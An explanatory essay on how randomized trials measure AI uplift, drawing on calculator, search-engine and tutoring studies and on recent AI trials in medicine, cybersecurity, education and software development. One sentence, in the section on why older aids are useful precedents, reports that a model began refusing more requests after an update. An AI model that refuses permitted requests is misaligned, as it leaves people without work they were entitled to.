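# What decades of field experiments on performance aids teach about measuring AI uplift

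## What uplift is and how a trial measures it

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI system makes to people's performance on a task, measured against a stated comparison condition. The comparison condition is what people have instead of the system, such as the internet, an older model or nothing. A trial might give one group of students a chatbot and another group only web search, ask both to plan the same experiment, and compare the results. Researchers made this kind of measurement before it was called uplift. For decades they have run trials of performance aids, which are tools or services that help a person do a task, such as calculators, search engines, decision aids and coaching. They ran into most of the problems that now affect studies of AI.

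Uplift became a working term in AI safety because developers deciding whether to release a model want to know what it would add to the abilities of someone who intends harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out the usual design in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*: one group has a frontier model, another has only alternate resources such as web search, and the gap between them indicates the risk the model adds. Developers also use the idea in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, ties one tier of biological and chemical risk to the help a model gives novices beyond the tools of 2021. Governments and independent evaluators run trials too. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating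 the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants.

The word "uplift" can mislead because it implies that the user does better. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, therefore prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, keep the term but call it a misnomer, since some trials find that AI access does not improve performance. As most researchers use the word, uplift can be negative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also argues that the notion "is not well defined" until someone specifies the actor, the actor's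 motives and the resources available. That is a fair point, and it applies to the comparison condition as well. A claim such as "this model gives 10 points of uplift" means little until the reader knows the task, who used the model and what the result was compared with.

### Why a model's own score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a model with no user involved. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can rerun them on new models. But a high score does not imply high uplift, because uplift is the difference between how well people perform with the model and without it, and a benchmark does not measure human performance.

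A language model can perform much better alone than people do when using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be involved and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the comparison group, so uplift on this outcome was negative.

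In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but only 34% of their suggestions were correct. Participants could hardly tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones, since 39% of the conditions they finally listed were correct. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Even so, the study is good evidence that users can miss the right answer even when the model is able to give it.

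*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the accuracy of the model alone, people alone and people with the model on each of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the improvement people got from using it was only about 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Noise from the limited number of human answers explains some of that weakness, but probably not most of it. The researchers calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of at least 0.88 between the model's accuracy and that of people using it, but they found about 0.45. The gap between GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b also shrank, from 25 percentage points when each model worked alone to less than 10 when people used them.

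A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well people will perform with the model, and only a study with human participants can show which. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models scored 0.422 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, while a model alone scored 0.605. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211.

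### Two outcomes per person, one of them observed

Suppose the task is a practical test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the aid and Y(0) without it. The effect of the aid on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the aid turns a fail into a pass, −1 if it turns a pass into a fail, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody observes this number, because a person takes the test either with the aid or without it. Taking the test twice does not help much, because by the second attempt the person has practised, or is tired, or has settled on an answer. Chang and colleagues worried about this, so they had some users try each question alone before opening the chatbot and let others use it from the start.

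What a trial can recover is the average effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over a population. The right-hand side requires only an average with the aid and an average without it, so two different groups can supply these if the groups are alike, and no one has to appear in both states. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences. A coin flip has no connection with skill, motivation or how a person would have done either way, so the mean result in the aided group estimates E[Y(1)] for the whole population, and the mean in the comparison group estimates E[Y(0)]. This reasoning would fail if people chose for themselves whether to use the aid, since early adopters of AI may be more skilled. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot trial that used random assignment, giving some of its 500 participants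 a language model for office-type tasks. Those with the model scored 25% more points on average, and the institute could attribute the difference to access, though it treats the size as preliminary.

Besides randomization, a trial requires that the aid stay the same throughout and that one person's result not depend on whether someone else has the aid. Paskov and colleagues report that AI makes both conditions hard to meet, because providers update models during studies and participants share what they learn.

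An average also hides the mixture of effects that produced it. Suppose 40% of people pass without the aid and 60% pass with it. The aid may have helped 20% of people pass who would otherwise have failed, and harmed nobody. It could also have helped all 60% who would have failed, and caused the other 40% to fail. The average effect is 20 percentage points in both cases, and the trial's data would look the same.

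A trial can still estimate effects within groups, because a group is only a smaller population. The effect for novices is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | novice], where the bar means "among", and researchers estimate it by comparing novices who had the aid with novices who did not. When such effects differ between groups, statisticians call them heterogeneous. Aguirre and colleagues found that on the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among participants they classed as novices and by 5 points among those they classed as technical. Most of their estimates were not statistically significant, so this is only a hint of a difference. Researchers also have to group people by something fixed before the trial starts, such as prior training, rather than by something the trial itself influences, such as how much they used the AI. A group effect is still an average,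 so an 18-point effect for novices does not mean that every novice gained.

### Uncertainty, and the difference between offering and using

A second trial with different people would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses how different. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. For success rates p₁ with the aid and p₀ without it, in groups of n₁ and n₀ people, an approximate interval is:

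(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

With 100 people in each group and success rates of 60% and 40%, the estimate is 20 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 34. If an interval includes zero, the aid may still have an effect, and the far end of the interval is the largest effect the trial could not rule out. Hard tasks make effects more difficult to detect. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks that Aguirre and colleagues set, with or without AI, so a comparison could show little difference.

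People also ignore aids that researchers give them. Intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the aid, so it measures the effect of offering the aid. Comparing those who used the aid with those who did not would undo the randomization, because the people who used it may be the ones who would have done well anyway.

The effect on people who use the aid differs from the effect of offering it. Suppose the offer raises success by 10 points, half of those offered the aid use it, nobody in the comparison group obtains it, and the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it. Then the whole gain comes from half the group, and the effect on users is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 points. Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with the effect on users beside it. The effect of the offer is relevant to an employer thinking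 of buying a tool for all staff. The effect on users is more relevant for a determined attacker who will certainly use the model, although volunteers who take up an aid in a trial may not resemble attackers in other ways. Some trials are designed to nearly remove the distinction. Bean and colleagues, for example, had everyone in the AI groups consult the model at least once per scenario.

### How big is the effect?

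When the outcome is success or failure, researchers can compare two groups' success rates by subtracting one from the other, which gives the risk difference, or by dividing one by the other, which gives the risk ratio. In statistics, "risk" means the probability of any outcome, good or bad. The choice of measure matters a great deal when success is rare. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the success rate but adds only 2 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by 1.5 and adds 20 points.

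When the outcome is a score, the usual measure is the standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If scores have an SD of 15 and the aid adds 6 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 SD. This lets researchers compare results from different tests, such as mathematics and writing. However, the same 6 points would be 0.6 SD in a more uniform group whose scores had an SD of 10, so a study of people who are similar to one another can report a larger effect even if the aid added no more points.

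An analyst can convert between the measures by assuming that success means scoring above a pass mark and that scores follow a bell curve. The SD effect is then how far the whole curve must shift to produce the observed change in the pass rate.

| Measure | 2% to 4% | 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 2 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| SD effect (bell curve assumed) | 0.30 | 0.51 |
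| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 20 | 200 |
| Rough 95% interval for the difference, 100 people per group | −3 to 7 points | 6 to 34 points |

The change from 2% to 4% is the larger one by the risk ratio but the smaller one by every other measure in the table. The effect of an improvement in ability on the pass rate also depends on the starting point. The 0.30 SD shift that lifts a 2% pass rate to 4%, a gain of 2 points, would lift a 40% pass rate to about 52%, a gain of 12. Risk ratios carry over poorly between populations for a related reason, since no aid can double a success rate of 60%. They are also unstable when successes are few. With 100 people per group, "doubled" can mean four successes against two.

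Medical papers often report an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of success divided by another's. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of one third has odds of 0.5. Bean and colleagues report that their comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people using the models had, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. Readers can easily mistake that for "76% more likely". If the AI users succeeded one third of the time, the comparison group's success rate would be about 47%, which is a risk ratio of 1.4, or 40% more likely.

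### Why older aids are useful precedents

Calculators, search engines, decision aids and coaching are useful precedents for AI because testing any of them requires estimating what people would have done without help. They also cover most of the ways an aid can relate to its user. A calculator takes over one step of the work. A search engine supplies information that the user still has to judge, a decision aid recommends an answer that the user can ignore, and a coach tries to produce improvements that last after the sessions end. A chatbot can do all of this in one conversation. Researchers have also had time to follow people who used the older aids, which isn't yet possible for a model released this year.

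One limit of the analogy is that AI systems change within months, whereas a pocket calculator does much the same today as it did decades ago. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had seen a model start refusing more requests after an update and had no way to get the earlier version back. Aguirre and colleagues finished their trial in January 2026 and published the results in May, and the models they name all date from 2025.

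Unlike calculators, AI systems can also complete whole tasks, such as an exam, on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, on most of the benchmarks with available data, the best model alone outscored novices who had models to help them. In that situation, someone who learned to hand over the entire task would do better than the trial's participants did. OpenAI's highest biological tier includes a model that completes the full engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human intervention, which a trial of human performance would not measure.

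## Testing people with the aid and after it is removed

Researchers can test people while they have a performance aid or after it is taken away. An aid can improve people's performance while they have it but worsen their performance without it, because when the aid does part of a task, people don't practice that part. A student with a calculator may get more sums right today but be slower to learn long division. Aids can also teach. A chatbot might explain a mistake so clearly that the user never makes it again.

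Measuring how using an aid affects later unaided performance requires a comparison group, just as measuring uplift does. Suppose people score 80 out of 100 with an aid and 55 after losing it. They have lost whatever the aid was adding to their scores, so the 25-point drop does not show that using it harmed their skill. Researchers need to know how people who never had the aid score on the same test. Using the aid improved skill by 5 points if those people score 50, and reduced it by 5 points if they score 60.

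### Calculators

Brookings, a US think tank, counted in 2016 more than 120 studies that compared students who used calculators with students who followed the same mathematics curriculum without them. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, Hembree (1984) combined 529 effects on achievement and attitude from 79 reports on school students, using meta-analysis, which averages effects across studies. Hembree and Dessart published the results in a journal two years later.

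Hembree separated the studies that let the calculator group use calculators on the test from those that did not. The results also depended on the students' ability:

| Students' ability | Calculators allowed on the test | No calculators on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Better at computation and problem solving | No benefit |
| Average | Better at computation and problem solving | Better at both, except for computation in grade 4 |
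| High | No effect on computation, moderate gain in problem solving | No benefit |

Low-ability students did better only while they had the calculator, perhaps because it did arithmetic they could not do themselves. Average students kept some of their gain when they went back to paper and pencil. So for most students, calculators improved unaided skills or left them about the same.

Grade 4, when children are about 9 or 10, was the exception. Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade appears to damage basic skills. A plausible explanation is that children that age are still learning arithmetic, so the calculator replaces practice they need. But with so many grades and skills tested, one bad result could also be due to chance, and later researchers had little data to check it with. Smith's 1997 meta-analysis found no significant effect on achievement in grades 4 to 6, but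 it covered only 24 studies. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies using Hembree's method. According to Brookings, fewer than 20% of the studies in the 2003 version of that work included students in grade 4 or below.

All three meta-analyses generally found that calculators do not harm paper-and-pencil skills, but this evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of Hembree's 79 reports were doctoral dissertations. In a typical calculator study of the time, one or more whole classes used calculators while others did not, and everyone took a test before and after. This design is much weaker than randomizing many students or classes, because a class's results also depend on its teacher. Averaging many such studies reduces the role of chance but does not remove a bias they share. The students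 also used calculators alongside ordinary lessons, so most still practised arithmetic by hand. The result may not hold for an aid that replaces that practice altogether.

### A chatbot and a tutor in one school

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of an AI aid in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

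The researchers assigned whole classes to three conditions, which differed only during practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions that included the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers. The table gives estimated scores out of 100 and the differences from the textbook group in standard deviations.

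| Condition during practice | Practice score, with the aid | Exam score, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 (+0.48 SD) | 27 (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | 65 (+1.26 SD) | 32 (−0.01 SD) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The 95% interval for the exam loss runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the harm could have been slight. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better on the exam than students with textbooks, with an interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. Practice scores alone would have made both aids look successful, especially GPT Tutor.

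Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm because students mainly used it as a crutch, and so missed the practice. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message its users sent most often, it was correct only 51% of the time. But if wrong answers had caused the harm, students should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Logical errors, the most common kind, sharply lowered practice scores but made no clear difference on the exam.

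That is probably right, but the evidence is not strong. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, since it had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The trial cannot show which difference prevented the loss.

### Adults after a short session with AI

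Adults, like schoolchildren, can do worse after losing an AI system. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in the US. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%, which the researchers took as a sign that AI users were less willing to persist.

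The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve enough by copying answers. This removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group than in the comparison group.

The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, as people who had used AI solved 71% of the problems and those who hadn't solved 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI scored 76% and the others scored 89%, and the AI users again skipped more. The experiments are good evidence of some immediate loss, but the second gives a better idea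 than the first of how large the loss is on fractions.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how people in the second experiment had used the AI. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But asking for answers may not have caused the whole loss. People who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, and leaving the AI unused is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. More able or more motivated people probably chose to work alone, even though the groups had similar scores on the short, easy test at the start.

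*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final phase. Some of that gap may exist because the participants who asked for help were the ones who needed it in the first place.

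These experiments involved skills that most adults had encountered before. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

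All 26 programmers with AI finished the tasks within the 35-minute limit, while 4 of the 26 without it did not. On average, the AI group was not faster by a statistically significant amount, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect of −0.74 SD. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be why they did better.

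Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four programmers handed over all the coding, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions, averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. Two others had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked; they averaged 86%. Because the groups were so small and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, these results only suggest that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

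Experimenters also have to make sure that participants don't use the aid during an unaided test. In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found participants using AI despite instructions not to, including on the quiz. The two researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The experiments with adults tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they do not show whether the losses last. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, pay also did not depend on correct answers, and people might have persisted longer with more at stake.

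### Doctors after months with AI

Studies of doctors cover longer periods, but their evidence on cause and effect is weaker. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

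A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without AI over the same months. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for those they had measured.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm.

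Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the rate in the last phase was almost no better than in the first. The raw figures make it look as though the doctors kept about half the gain because the mix of doctors changed. The three who had found polyps least often before AI did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, down from about 100 each in the first, so the other doctors' higher rates counted for more in the total. An unmeasured change in the mix of patients could distort the Polish results in a similar way.

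Experienced doctors in Norway showed no significant change, at 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no deskilling. But their interval for this group includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also had only six experienced doctors and measured a slightly different outcome, so it does not refute the Polish result. It is still unclear whether months of AI use make experienced doctors worse when they work without it.

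### Which measure a study needs

Aided performance is the right measure when people will keep the aid. An employer who plans to keep paying for a tool wants to know how much work staff do with it, and a hospital that always runs detection software wants to know how many growths doctors find while it is on.

Unaided performance matters when people may lose the aid or have to check its work. Shen and Tamkin tested error-finding and code reading because programmers need those skills to supervise code that AI writes. In such jobs, losing unaided skill can eventually lower aided performance too, because people will miss more of the AI's mistakes. Companies cannot easily see this happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show how they apply existing skills, while controlled studies can measure learning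 only on a small scale.

For misuse, whether to test people with the model or after it is removed depends on whether a malicious user can keep it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever the developer later decides, so performance with the model is the relevant measure. The same is true if a banned user can switch to an equally good model. If a developer can really cut off access, for example by closing an account partway through a months-long project, the relevant measure is what the person can do after losing it.

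Even then, an exam-style test would understate the remaining risk, because a person who loses access to a model still has the instructions, code and designs it produced. A study of withdrawn access should therefore take away only the model and let participants keep their notes and saved conversations. A trial could add this condition, which lies between aided and unaided work, as a separate group.

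The experiments in which people did worse after losing AI are not a reason to worry less about attackers, because the comparison groups spent the same session practising the task, often with correct answers to learn from. Without AI, a would-be attacker might never get far enough to practise. With it, they could learn something from the model, even if less than a diligent student would. Attackers who expect to lose access also have a reason to ask for explanations, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants just wanted answers.

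Other aids may neither improve nor harm how people perform once the aid is removed. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do more data science with AI, but lost that extra ability when their access ended. If misuse followed that pattern, cutting off access would remove most of the uplift, apart from whatever the person had saved.

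A trial can measure both effects by randomizing people twice. Half the participants prepare with the AI and half without it, and then half of each group take the final test with the AI. Among people tested without the AI, the difference in scores between those who prepared with it and those who didn't is its effect on unaided skill. Among people who prepared without the AI, the difference in scores between those tested with it and those tested without it is the immediate benefit of having it. The group that had the AI throughout shows whether practice with the AI makes people better at using it. The calculator studies that allowed calculators on the test could not separate these effects, because the students who had a calculator for the test had also spent weeks or months learning with one.

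## Choosing a comparison group and keeping it

Whether researchers test people with an aid or after taking it away, they have to decide what the comparison group may use instead. Suppose 5% of people complete a task with no help, 20% complete it with the internet, and 24% complete it with the internet and a model. The model's uplift is 19 percentage points (a risk ratio of 4.8) if the comparison group has nothing, and 4 points (a risk ratio of 1.2) if it has the internet. The 15-point difference comes from the internet, which people could already use.

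The more realistic comparison also needs more participants. A trial needs about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 19-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,700 per group to detect the 4-point gap. A team with a small budget can therefore get a clear answer only from the less realistic comparison, even though the realistic one addresses the question that matters.

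The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that what comparison groups get varies widely. Some trials allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so even a group working "without AI" has some earlier tool. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice of no tool, a dummy interface, an alternative tool or standard practice for the comparison group. They also want the groups to differ only in access to AI, because if one group gets both a chatbot and an hour of training, the trial cannot separate their effects.

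### What the search-engine experiments compared

Chen, Jeon and Kim (2014) had people answer questions either on the web or in a university library, and those on the web were much faster. A university library is one of the best older tools for answering questions, so people with no library nearby would presumably have gained more from search engines.

Westbrook and colleagues (2005) used a weaker comparison. Clinicians answered questions about patients from their own knowledge, searched an online information system, and answered again. They got more answers right after searching, although they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Comparing clinicians with themselves removes differences in skill between groups, but the clinicians also had more time to think before their second answer. A group that answered twice without searching would have shown how much the extra time helped.

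In the best-known experiment in Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), people typed trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the information remembered more of it than those who expected it to be saved. People often cite the paper as evidence that search engines weaken memory, but this experiment compared saved files with erased ones, and nobody in it used a search engine.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated a different experiment from the same paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, and did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) found worse memory for saved information, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save it. So people may put less effort into remembering what they expect to look up, a much narrower claim than the popular one.

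### When search itself contains AI

Many AI trials now use ordinary search as the comparison. In the trial of chatbots for medical questions, the comparison group could search the web, and several biology trials have internet-only groups. But search engines increasingly use AI, sometimes by showing a written answer above the links. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) banned generative AI in one condition but still allowed search engines, and noted that these sometimes use AI.

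Uplift can shrink when the comparison group's tools improve, even if the model has not got worse. If AI answers in search raise the comparison group's success from 20% to 23%, a model that takes people to 24% now adds 1 percentage point instead of 4. Researchers can block AI answers, which keeps the comparison stable but makes it less like what people really use, or allow them, which means results from different years are not comparable. Either way, they should report exactly which tools the comparison group had and when.

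### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The argument for measuring it is that a developer's decision can affect only this added risk. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little. Comparing the new model with no tools at all would count harm that would happen anyway as the model's.

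The main objection is that many small steps can add up. If 20% of attempts at a dangerous task succeed with the internet and no AI, five releases that each add 4 percentage points would raise the success rate to 40%.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the internet without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
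| 3 | 32% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 40% | 4 points | 20 points |

If a policy required stronger safeguards at 10 points of uplift, no release would reach the threshold when compared with the one before it, even though the success rate has doubled by the end. The third release would reach it if the comparison were with the internet without AI. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

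The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A single developer cannot undo its competitors' releases, so marginal risk is a reasonable guide to what one more release would change. A regulator setting a rule for every developer can affect all five releases, so it should consider the whole 20 points. Developers also face a bad incentive if each can justify a release by citing the others' models as existing tools. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs only on its own servers, so that model is a less permanent part of the baseline than one whose weights are public.

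One solution is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI did when it tied a biological risk tier to the tools of 2021. But the world of 2021 gets harder to recreate over time. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes doing without a comparison group. Researchers would estimate how long a task would have taken someone in 2022 without AI, then time a person doing it with the latest model. That would be cheap, at roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks, but the result would depend heavily on the estimate. METR's trials of software developers show how badly people can misjudge how AI affects their work.

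### METR's first developer trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether AI speeds up experienced programmers doing their normal work. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were open source, meaning anyone can read the code, and averaged over a million lines.

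Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study randomized tasks instead of people, so the developers served as their own comparison group and differences in their skill could not distort the result.

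The researchers measured the change in time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

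The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were by chance somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. The forecasts were useful for this because the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI.

Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The models also had no access to unwritten knowledge about these projects. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes, but the trial was too small to test each one.

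Few developers broke the rules. In the recordings the researchers checked, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Some cheating would make the two conditions more alike, but it could not easily turn a real speed-up into a slowdown.

The result is good evidence about these developers using the tools of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general. Becker and colleagues suggest that AI could greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if effects vary as much across AI trials as they do across medical and economic trials, the results of a repeat trial could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more.

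### The follow-up, when developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust the second trial's estimates.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
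|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up estimates are consistent with no effect. But if we treat the two results as independent, chance would not easily produce a change from 19% longer to 18% shorter. The change is reasonable evidence that AI had become more useful to this kind of developer, though the 10 who came back may differ from the 6 who did not.

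Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, probably those who expected the most from it. Others joined but kept some tasks out of the trial. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had done this because they did not want to do those tasks without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20 hours alone. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial, where one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on important or daunting tasks.

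Holding back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to 24 minutes each and makes no difference to the other 70. Across all 100 tasks, AI reduces the total from 200 hours to 152, a saving of 24%. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the tasks the developer submits, but those tasks don't represent all 100.

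Some developers also left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This is a more serious problem because it undermines the randomization. If people abandon the slowest tasks only when they lack AI, the remaining no-AI tasks will look too quick, and AI will again seem less useful than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. That seems right for the refusals and the missing tasks, but other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. AI also changed which tasks people chose and how much documentation and testing they did. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered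 more than the pay cut, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

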